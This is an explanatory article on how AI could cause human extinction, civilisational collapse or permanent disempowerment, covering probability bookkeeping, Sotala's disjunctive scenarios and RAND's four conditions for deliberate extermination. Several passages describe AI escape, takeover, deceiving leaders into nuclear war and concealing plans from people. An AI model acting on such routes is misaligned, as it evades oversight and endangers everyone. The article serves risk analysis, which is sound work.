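# How AI could cause human extinction or civilisational collapse: separate routes, their conditions and their combined probability

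## What counts as extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways in which AI systems, or people using them, could do lasting damage to humanity as a whole. Writers use the term for very different outcomes. Everyone might die, civilisation might collapse and leave survivors, or people might live on, perhaps comfortably, but no longer have any say in what happens to them. The central question is what must be true for AI to kill everyone, and what happens if only some of those conditions hold. Most people might still be alive after AI had brought down power grids and governments, so an argument for extinction also has to explain what would happen to them.

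### The outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three possible endpoints of a disaster involving AI: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. The paper is a preprint (a paper circulated before peer review) and purely conceptual. It estimates no probabilities, so it is not evidence of how likely these outcomes are, but it is useful for distinguishing claims that people tend to conflate.

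Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived, and one that left the survivors sterile would count only once the last of them had died. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses a slightly looser definition, which requires a catastrophe to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The strict definition may be met within a lifetime of the looser one, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that this depends on assumptions about biology and about what technology the survivors still have.

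Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and institutions that sustain global civilisation, but one that some people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no numerical threshold. Measuring a collapse would require choosing which functions matter, measuring how much of each had been lost, and deciding in advance what would count as recovery. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. It is irreversible if the survivors have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one.

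Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose for good any real influence over their future. Handing decisions to machines does not count by itself, since people can often take them back. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe one way it could happen without any AI system plotting against people. They argue that economies and states serve human wants partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both have always needed human labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens think.

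Existential catastrophe is the umbrella term for an event that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced an influential version of the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. "Terminal" includes damage that leaves the victims alive but crippled beyond recovery, so the concept covered more than death from the start.

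In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) later divided existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity would be stuck with: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Sienicki and Sienicki draw on both authors but replace dystopia with disempowerment, which isn't quite the same. A permanent dictatorship run by a few people with the help of AI is a dystopia, but some humans are still in charge. People living pleasantly under machine management would be disempowered, though their lives might not look dystopian to them. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence would have to be distributed among people for humanity to count as having it.

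Usage is looser than these definitions. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), points out that many writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh does so deliberately in his review.

Human extinction also may not always be an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) argues that if other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience, which could in principle include AI systems, took humanity's place, the disappearance of the species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Similarly, the forum post *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the point and say they count extinction as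 existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. Whether extinction counts as existential affects how much the long-term future would lose if humans died out, but not whether AI could kill everyone.

### Why the outcomes do not form a scale

Because of disempowerment, these outcomes can't be ranked on a single scale from disruption to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of humanity by three separate quantities (biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency) and point out that the three share no unit. Billions of healthy, prosperous people could permanently lose all influence over their future, which would be an existential catastrophe. A disaster that left only a small band of survivors would kill far more people, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if they could still rebuild.

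Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could be disempowered in a prosperous economy. In relative disempowerment, the share of income that goes to human labour falls toward zero while the economy booms, and people live well on capital, redistribution or a basic income. The usual economic statistics look healthy, but AI systems direct more and more economic activity toward ends that have nothing to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy is still very rich on paper.

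Disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, according to the paper, so the outcomes can overlap. Disempowerment may be a lasting state or a stage leading to another outcome. It can also overlap with collapse. Survivors might be able to restore farming, industry and government, which would make the collapse recoverable, and still have permanently lost control over their future to AI systems that survived the disaster.

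One outcome can also hinder another. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts in which humans gradually lose influence, those accounts share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. A collapse that wrecked the chip factories would interrupt that progress.

The same cause can also lead to different outcomes. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI with enormous intellectual advantages over humans) among the causes of both sudden extinction and a future that lasts but realises only a narrow range of what was possible.

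### Disruption without collapse, collapse without extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that global disruption does not imply civilisational collapse, and that collapse does not imply human extinction. There is a historical example of each, though the second comes with a large reservation.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 reached six continents and remote Pacific islands. In a newspaper essay, *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), Ord estimates that it infected about a third of the world's population and killed 3–6%. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the share killed at 1–5% and notes that estimates of the death toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million. The pandemic counts as a "global catastrophe" under a proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but not under one that requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Civilisation did not collapse.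 Ord remarks that the pandemic had very little apparent effect on the world's development, and that the First World War, with fewer deaths, seems to have changed history more.

The end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean is an example of collapse without extinction. According to a University of Pennsylvania page on the period (2023), attackers destroyed most of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece around 1200 BC, after centuries of extensive trade and diplomacy. The old hierarchy of kings, warriors, priests and officials disappeared, along with Linear B, the script the palaces used for their records. People continued to live in Greece and eventually began writing again, in a different script.

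The Bronze Age collapse was regional, so survivors could still trade with and learn from other societies. A worldwide collapse would leave no outside societies. The Bronze Age case shows that a society can lose its institutions and even its writing without its people dying out, but it provides little evidence about the odds of extinction after a global collapse.

### Permanence needs its own argument

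All three endpoints include a claim of permanence. For extinction, that claim needs little further argument, because a species with no living members doesn't come back by itself. For collapse and disempowerment, it needs evidence that people can't recover what they lost, and even good evidence of terrible damage shows only how much they lost. Sienicki and Sienicki put the burden on whoever claims that a collapse is irreversible to show why restoration would stay out of reach. A failure to recover by some date doesn't show this.

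Two things might make a collapse permanent. Bostrom suggests that modern civilisation may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, so that a primitive society could not redevelop advanced technology. But he also notes that survivors who inherit plenty of information about past technology would have an easier time than their ancestors had. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment. In both cases, the collapse is permanent because of a further condition, depleted resources or a ruined environment, which a critic can dispute separately.

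For disempowerment, the extra condition would have to be something that keeps humans from ever regaining control. Two of Greaves's thought experiments show how hard this is to define. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and advanced technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, with around a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. Strictly speaking, the loss isn't permanent, because a good future remains possible, but Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. In the second, AI has made the dictatorship impossible to overthrow, so the loss is permanent, but only the inner circle has evidence of this and everyone else still rationally hopes for liberation.

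She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. She says 90% would be a natural threshold and 50% would also be reasonable. If life under the regime is worth close to nothing, the takeover with the 1% chance of escape removes about 99% of the expected value and meets either threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki reach roughly the same result by asking whether any *realistic* means of restoration remains. Both approaches still require a judgement about how small a chance must be before it stops being realistic.

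### Over what period?

Every species dies out eventually. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, and Greaves notes that even if humanity spread far beyond the Earth, it would not survive the heat death of the universe. People therefore worry about premature extinction, which has to be defined over a stated period.

The probability of extinction depends heavily on the period it covers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. At exactly that rate, the chance is about 1 in 8,700 over a century and roughly 68% over a million years. He also relays a caution that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. The period matters for collapse too, because an assessment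 that stops at the year 2100 gives no way to distinguish a collapse from which people recover in 2300 from one that never ends.

### The language of probability

Human extinction has never happened, so most probabilities in this field are not frequencies. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but there was a risk given what people knew then, and Bostrom counts it as the first existential risk humans created. A probability of this kind depends on what people know as well as on the world, so it can be reasonable and still turn out to be far wrong. Even a very low estimated chance of survival does not count as extinction.

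Most arguments about AI and extinction have several steps, and for these one needs conditional probability: the probability of one thing given that another has happened, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". The chance that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

As an invented example, if AI has a 10% chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe this century, and the chance of extinction given such a catastrophe is 5%, then the chance of both is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. This method works whether or not the two events influence each other. In practice, people mistakenly replace the 5% with the overall chance of extinction, which is valid only if a catastrophe makes no difference to that chance. It presumably makes a large difference. The 0.5% also excludes extinction without such a catastrophe, which needs a separate estimate.

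Adding the probabilities of these outcomes is also risky because the outcomes can overlap. Suppose that irreversible collapse has a probability of 4% and permanent disempowerment 10%. The probability of at least one of them is 14% if they never occur together and 10% if every irreversible collapse also brings disempowerment. Without knowing the overlap, one can only say that the probability is somewhere from 10% to 14%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint does not in general give the chance of avoiding all of them.

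A probability also needs a stated outcome. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord compares his own figure with that of the astronomer Martin Rees and says they are "estimating different things". He thinks Rees would put the chance of extinction lower than 1 in 6. Similarly, people often quote p(doom), the popular shorthand for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, without saying which catastrophe they mean.

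A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome by itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh's remarks on natural pandemics illustrate the difference. For a disease to be the main cause of human extinction, it would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. Both conditions are necessary, but neither is sufficient, because many people would survive a very lethal disease that stayed in one region or a mild one that spread everywhere.

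With AI, a condition can be necessary for one route but not for another. An AI system that acts on its own against its developers needs a good deal of autonomy, but a person who uses AI as a weapon may need a system with hardly any, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Showing that a condition does not hold therefore rules out extinction only by the routes that need it. Even then, a route that lacks something necessary for extinction may still meet all the conditions for collapse.

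## How different sets of conditions lead to different outcomes

People usually estimate the risk from AI by listing the conditions for a disaster and deciding how they combine. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if all the conditions hold, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions. Nate Soares, who works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, argues that any of several conditions could bring about a catastrophe.

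The probability of disaster depends heavily on whether it requires every condition in a set or just one. Suppose there are five conditions, each with a 50% probability and none affecting the others. The probability of disaster is about 3% if all five are required and about 97% if any one is enough.

### The formulas

A conjunctive model of a disaster D with conditions C1 to Ck has the form

D = C1 and C2 and … and Ck.

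To get its probability, one multiplies the conditions in turn, each given the ones before it:

P(D) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × … × P(Ck | C1 and … and Ck−1).

D can't happen without each condition, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. A disjunctive model has the form

D = C1 or C2 or … or Ck.

Here the probability of D is at least that of the most likely condition and at most the sum of all the conditions' probabilities. With two conditions, it is exactly P(C1) + P(C2) − P(C1 and C2). The last term is subtracted because adding P(C1) and P(C2) counts the cases where both conditions hold twice.

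Adding a requirement to a conjunctive model can only lower the estimated probability, and adding an alternative to a disjunctive model can only raise it, so the estimate depends a good deal on what the modeller chooses to list.

The EA Forum page describes both kinds of model as simplifying assumptions, since real conditions can interact in both ways. Its example of a mixture is

D = (C1 and C2) or C3.

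C1 might be that an AI system turns against its developers, C2 that nobody manages to stop it, and C3 that a war fought with automated weapons escalates out of control. If the probability that C1 and C2 both occur is 6% and the probability of C3 is 4%, then the probability of D is between 6% and 10%, depending on how likely C3 is to occur together with both C1 and C2.

### Minimal sets

A standard way to simplify any such mixture is to find its minimal sets, which are the groups of conditions that are enough for the disaster but would not be enough if any one condition were removed. For D = (C1 and C2) or C3, the minimal sets are {C1, C2} and {C3}. The group {C1, C3} is also enough for the disaster, but it is not minimal because C3 is enough alone.

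This can change how a risk looks. Suppose a disaster needs an attack and a failed defence. The attack could come from a hostile AI system or from terrorists, and the defence could fail because the same AI system disables it or because of a power cut:

(AI or terrorists) and (AI or power cut).

This scenario has two requirements, but a hostile AI system is enough to meet both. Multiplying out the brackets and removing the redundant combinations leaves two sufficient sets of conditions, {AI} and {terrorists, power cut}. The terrorists can therefore succeed without the AI system only if there happens to be a power cut.

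A commenter in the forum thread *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* makes the general point. Take any statement whose truth depends on a set of true-or-false conditions, such as the statement that rapidly self-improving AI wipes out humanity. One can always write it as a disjunction of conjunctions or, equally well, as a conjunction of disjunctions. The commenter calls the choice between the labels a "false dichotomy". (If some facts would prevent the disaster, such as a working shutdown procedure, their absence has to go on the list as a condition.)

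D = (C1 and C2) or C3 can also be written as D = (C1 or C3) and (C2 or C3), which shows that people must prevent C3 and at least one of C1 and C2 to avoid D. In general, the more ways there are for a disaster to happen, the more things have to go right to avoid it. According to the forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, Soares reasons similarly when he infers that disaster is disjunctive from a list of things that must all go right for alignment to succeed. The post finds many of the items reasonable but considers some of them quite likely given the others, one at above 95%, so it argues that the length of the list does not show that success is unlikely.

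The probability of disaster depends on which sets of conditions are sufficient and how likely each set is, so asking whether the risk is conjunctive or disjunctive is a poor way to judge it. If disaster requires ten conditions, and each has a 99% chance of holding given the ones before, the chance of disaster is still about 90%. Ten alternative routes with a probability of 0.1% each add up to at most 1%.

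For people who like the labels, the same author puts the overall chance of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually) at about 25%. A single AGI project would cause disaster only if the system had goals that gave it a reason to take over, its developers failed to align it, it got access to real-world resources, and it was powerful enough to succeed. For the first such project, the author guesses 35%, 25%, 75% and 80% for these conditions, each given the ones before, which multiply to 5.25%. A much more pessimistic set of guesses (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%) still gives only about 45%. The overall figure is higher than 5.25% because there will probably be many projects, and a disaster in any of them would be enough.

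That 25% is the author's judgement, not a calculation from the 5.25%. If each project independently carried a 5.25% risk, six projects would be enough to pass 25%, but the author expects a very large number of projects with highly correlated outcomes, and expects the risk per project to fall. The estimate also treats takeover and "doom" as one event, so it can't be used to work out how much of the 25% is extinction.

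Each outcome needs its own list of minimal sets of conditions. A set that causes extinction through collapse contains all the conditions needed for collapse and at least one more. The list for extinction may also include sets that cause it without a prior collapse.

### Sotala's case for many scenarios

In a 2018 blog post, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the researcher Kaj Sotala objected that most discussion of AGI followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who think only about that story may overlook others. Critics can also fairly object that the story depends on many specific details, each of which makes it less likely. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), the book chapter that the post summarises, therefore looks for alternatives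 at each step.

An AI system can be dangerous if it is superhuman in just one field where it could do damage, and Sotala discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How capable the system would have to be depends on how good the defences are. Human-level intelligence can be enough if the system controls a nuclear arsenal, because it could then start a world war.

The AI doesn't have to escape either. Developers might release it on purpose because they want to make money, are criminals, think it deserves freedom, trust it, or are desperate. Or it might officially remain an adviser to a company where nobody dares to overrule it because its advice has always been right.

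Sotala also distinguishes two levels of power. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom, is enough to achieve complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is enough to cause a global catastrophe, which Sotala defines as ten million deaths or more. An AI system that could eventually gain a decisive advantage might act before it had one, despite a poor chance of success, if it expected a rival system to move sooner. The result could be hundreds of millions of deaths without a takeover, and the turmoil could make it harder for institutions to handle the next dangerous system.

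Each scenario for an AI catastrophe requires several conditions to hold together, but only one scenario has to occur. Sotala builds example scenarios by combining one choice from each of several categories. The "classic takeover" involves a decisive advantage, an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself), an escape and a single AI that waits until it is highly capable before acting. "The wars of the desperate AIs" involves a major advantage, a few dangerous abilities, escapes and many AIs that act early.

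It is also mainly a case about loss of control and catastrophe. None of the four example scenarios explicitly ends with everyone dead. In the classic takeover, humanity ceases to be the dominant player on Earth. In the wars of the desperate AIs, the systems do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Another scenario ends with society dependent on AI systems that make all the decisions, and the last ends with one company dominating the world on the advice of its AI. Any of them would need additional conditions to become an extinction scenario.

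The scenarios can also overlap. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) pointed out that an AI system that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might also find a way to become far more powerful all at once. Adding up the scenarios' probabilities would count such a future twice.

Critics have replied that listing alternative routes to disaster does not amount to an argument. In a forum discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, one critic told Sotala that he had left out a lot of what would have to happen. More generally, critics require each alternative to be plausible on its own and to lead to disaster even if everything else goes well. Someone who says that failed alignment, human misuse or a breakdown of coordination would each be fatal has to explain why misuse would be fatal even if alignment had been solved, and do the same for the other two. Each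 explanation tends to rest on further assumptions. For example, the claim that disaster is likely if there are fewer than twenty years to prepare assumes that nobody can solve the problem in that time and that early accidents would not make governments change course.

The demand is reasonable when the claim is that any of the alternatives would be fatal. It is too strong when the claim is only that the total risk exceeds the risk of the classic story, because one additional plausible route is enough to show that. People who use conjunctive models must likewise show that every condition on their list is necessary, because the model omits any route that avoids one of them. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* acknowledges this and names some exceptions to the four conditions, such as a system without goals that causes the disaster directly.

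Sotala also had practical reasons. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the 2018 post asked whether it was meant to answer the complaint about details or to guide safeguards, since some safeguards that would fail against a superintelligence might work against a weaker system. Sotala replied that it was meant to do both.

### An invented example

The following example shows how partly different sets of conditions can produce collapse and extinction. All its probabilities are invented.

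Civilisation will collapse if AI causes large-scale harm and attempts to intervene fail. There is a 10% chance that both conditions hold. For everyone to die by this route also requires three more conditions: there is some means of reaching isolated survivors, such as those on remote islands; an AI system can keep running without people to supply its electricity and spare parts; and that system has a reason to continue. Given a collapse, the chance that all three hold is 5%, so the chance of extinction through collapse is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

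There is also a takeover route, in which an AI system with no motive to keep humans alive seizes power while the power grid, factories and governments are still working. It then kills everyone without civilisation having collapsed first. The chance of this is 2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no future contains both the collapse and the takeover.

| What holds | Outcome | Invented probability |
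|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm and failed intervention, but not all three further conditions | Collapse with survivors | 9.5% |
| Large-scale harm, failed intervention and all three further conditions | Collapse, then extinction | 0.5% |
| Takeover by an AI system with no motive to keep humans alive | Extinction without prior collapse | 2% |
| None of these | Neither outcome | 88% |

The total probability of extinction is 2.5%, made up of 2% from futures where civilisation does not collapse first and 0.5% from futures where it does. The probability of extinction, collapse or both is 12%, because adding their separate probabilities gives 12.5% but counts that 0.5% twice.

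In this example, collapse is four times as likely as extinction, but most of the extinction risk comes from the takeover, which doesn't depend on a collapse. Counting only the extinctions that follow a collapse would give a risk of 0.5%, a fifth of the total. That estimate correctly assumes that humanity would nearly always survive a collapse, but the assumption doesn't apply to the takeover.

The example also shows that the measure that helps most against one outcome may do little against the other. If better emergency planning halved the chance of collapse, the combined probability of collapse or extinction would fall from 12% to 7%, but the probability of extinction would fall only from 2.5% to 2.25%. Halving the chance of the takeover would reduce the probability of extinction to 1.5%, but the combined probability would fall only to 11%.

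The 5% depends heavily on whether all three further conditions are necessary. Suppose it came from a 40% chance that there is a means of reaching the survivors, a 25% chance that the AI system can run without people and a 50% chance that it has a reason to continue, with each chance assuming the earlier conditions are met. If the harm could keep spreading after the AI system had shut down, the last two conditions would no longer be needed. The chance of extinction given collapse would then be 40%, and the total chance of extinction would rise from 2.5% to 6%.

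### The accounting identity

Sienicki and Sienicki give a general formula for this kind of bookkeeping. Let K be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment). Every possible future either contains K or doesn't, so

P(E) = P(E and K) + P(E and not K).

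By the multiplication rule, P(E and K) equals P(K) × P(E | K). Substituting this gives

P(E) = P(K) × P(E | K) + P(E and not K).

Existential risk equals the probability of a catastrophe times the probability of a permanent endpoint given a catastrophe, plus the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint without one.

The formula does not assume independence, because the multiplication rule also holds for dependent events. The causes behind the two terms may also be connected. For instance, weak safeguards might raise both terms. Adding them is still exact, because no future can both contain the catastrophe and lack it.

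In the invented example, with collapse as K and extinction as E, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 2.5%. Without the second term, it would give only 0.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the term may be omitted only if one explicitly assumes it is zero. It is easy to omit it without noticing, by picturing extinction as the last stage of a worsening disaster and asking only whether the survivors would die out.

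The size of the second term depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A takeover that killed everyone would surely be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, even if no collapse came before it. If K includes such a takeover, then in the example P(K) is 12%, P(E | K) is about 21% and the second term is zero, but the total is still 2.5%. Two people could therefore put the chance of extinction given catastrophe at 5% and 21% while disagreeing only about what "catastrophe" means.

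With the broader definition, dropping the second term doesn't make the example's estimate of extinction risk less accurate. It could make an estimate of existential risk as a whole much less accurate, because people might permanently lose their influence by gradually handing decisions over to AI, without any catastrophe.

The conditional probability of extinction given collapse can also mislead people about whether a safeguard works. Suppose a new measure cuts the chance of collapse from 10% to 5%, but mostly by preventing collapses that people would have survived, so the chance of extinction through collapse falls only from 0.5% to 0.4%. The conditional probability then rises from 5% to 8%, even though both risks have fallen. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend looking at the joint probabilities.

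The identity does not show what causes what. A future in which civilisation collapses and people later die out for an unrelated reason still counts towards the first term. To say that the collapse led to the extinction, one has to explain how.

### Four ways for a catastrophe to start

The conditions for the catastrophe also depend on the route to it. Sienicki and Sienicki list them separately for four routes: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. All four lists include the AI system's capability, its access to the outside world and weak safeguards, but their other conditions differ.

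Autonomous misalignment, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways that violate its intended goals or limits, depends on the most conditions. These include the misalignment itself, autonomy, persistence (the ability to keep an activity going) and strategic competence (the ability to anticipate opposition and adapt to it).

Misuse adds only one condition, which is that someone intends to cause harm. The system may do exactly what that person asks, so making it follow instructions more faithfully offers no protection. The risk depends on how much more the person can do with AI than with ordinary tools and information.

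Organisational failure also depends on weaknesses in the organisation that runs the system. Developers, managers, operators and regulators may each make choices that seem reasonable to them but together leave a dangerous gap that nobody is responsible for checking. Competition adds pressure to deploy, so companies or states that care about safety may still cut testing short because they expect their rivals to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition often works through the other routes and doesn't start a disaster by itself, so adding its probability to theirs as a fourth route would count some disasters twice.

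A safeguard can therefore block one route without affecting another. For example, perfect alignment with the user's wishes would remove a condition for autonomous misalignment but leave all the conditions for misuse in place.

Not every factor in these lists is necessary for a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe them as factors to investigate, and they object to multiplying them all together because a zero for any one would make the whole risk zero. A system can cause lasting effects through a single action, without persistence, and it can make a disastrous error without strategy. Even a system that can only produce text has some influence if people act on what it writes. A conjunctive model that treated all seven factors for autonomous misalignment as necessary would leave out every disaster that could happen without one of them, so its estimate would be too low.

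The four lists cover how a catastrophe begins but not what happens to the survivors, whose chances may depend on how it began. A person who uses a barely autonomous AI system as a weapon might bring down civilisation, but no AI system would then be capable of going after the survivors. That route would lead to extinction only if the weapon itself reached everyone or people carried on the killing.

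## What an AI would need to exterminate humanity deliberately

The survivors of a catastrophe would be in far more danger if an AI system were deliberately trying to kill them. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether such a system could succeed. Vermeer summarises the main findings in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

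### The RAND study

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. To try to disprove it, they worked out how an AI system might exploit three hazards commonly regarded as existential risks (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change). They counted only the death of everyone as extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would ever try.

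Three failed scenarios wouldn't prove this hypothesis, because an AI system might use another method, though a single convincing scenario would refute it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easier to defend, since a scenario can be a serious worry without being conclusive.

The team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world's nine nuclear arsenals. There are too many people in too many places to target directly, and too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. This conclusion doesn't depend on the safeguards around the arsenals working.

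The team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat because engineered pathogens could probably be close to 100% lethal and AI could help them spread around the world quickly. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main limitation is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them in some other way.

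Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. Deliberate geoengineering (large-scale interference with the climate) could. Industry can produce greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. An AI system would have to organise their production and evade international monitoring.

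The study therefore supports its starting hypothesis less than the headline of The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) suggests. Of the three deliberate attacks, only the nuclear one clearly supports the hypothesis. The article quotes the report as calling geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about. They couldn't determine whether extinction by pathogens was likely, but they couldn't rule it out.

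Assessing the hazards one at a time probably also makes extinction look harder than it would be. The authors acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods. Each method would then only have to kill the people the others had missed, so a weapon that could never cause extinction by itself might still contribute to it.

### The four conditions

According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity:

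1. an objective to cause extinction;
2. control of whatever equipment the attack depends on, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it, because full extinction would require further action after society had started to collapse.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these conditions were missing. Vermeer doesn't give them probabilities, and multiplying four separate guesses would be a mistake because the conditions depend on one another. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would already control many physical systems, and one that was good at persuasion might talk people into giving it that control.

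An attempt that failed to kill everyone could still do enormous damage. RAND concludes only that such an attempt would fall short of extinction, so what would happen instead has to be inferred, and it depends on which condition is missing.

### Control of physical systems

An AI without control of the relevant physical systems would have to work through people. It might deceive leaders into starting a war or recruit helpers for an attack, and either could kill a great many people. But most helpers would presumably stop once they realised they would die too, and the AI would have no way to pursue the survivors itself. The result would probably be mass death, perhaps with civilisational collapse, but not extinction.

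The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how AI is already moving into biological research, cyber operations, military decision-making and nuclear stability, though the leading systems still performed unevenly in May 2026. It recommends independent review, audit logs and other measures to preserve meaningful human control. An AI system that helps an officer interpret a warning has some influence over the outcome, but it doesn't control the missiles.

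However, an AI may be able to start a nuclear war just by influencing people. RAND researchers considered three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could deliberately build AI into the chain of decisions, AI could gain unauthorised control, or it could deceive the people who decide, which wouldn't require control of any weapon.

Robots might eventually give AI systems a more general kind of control. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, counts self-driving cars, drones and household machines among the millions of robots already in use. It warns that such machines may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. An attacker who found a weakness common to many models could use robots that people already own instead of building new ones. The attacker could be a state, a criminal group or an AI system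 acting on its own.

The damage the paper describes is far short of extinction. In its most detailed example, robots and vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, endangering the million people who live or work nearby and disrupting a third of America's container-shipping capacity. The paper adds that if robots had taken over much of the repair work before the attack, there might be too few trained people to restore services. This would make a collapse more likely, but it wouldn't help an AI system find people who had fled to remote places. The paper also says that many problems remain to be solved before the general-purpose AI models being developed for robots become practical.

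### Persuasion and concealment

If an AI system had everything it needed except the ability to deceive and persuade, people would probably discover its plans early. They could then cut off its power, recall its machines or attack its data centres. The attempt would probably fail, though the death toll would depend on how far it had got.

That assumes people could still stop it. An AI system that already ran its own factories and power supply and could defend them might no longer need secrecy, because discovery could come too late to make a difference. How much secrecy it needs also depends on the hazard. Geoengineering on the necessary scale would require a long period of industrial production that nobody stopped, whereas a plan to cause a pandemic would presumably need to stay secret only until the pathogen had spread.

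There is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a paper with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with plans registered in advance, covering 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus.

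The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. In the last experiment, which measured behaviour as well as opinions, the AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results support part of RAND's third condition. Many people would gladly give money to a well-known children's charity, and donors have nothing to hide. The experiments didn't test what an AI system would need to do to prepare to exterminate humanity. It would have to get people to do dangerous or criminal things over a long period, or at least to do harmless-looking things without discussing them with each other. It would also have to persuade them while others, perhaps with their own AI systems, tried to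 warn them.

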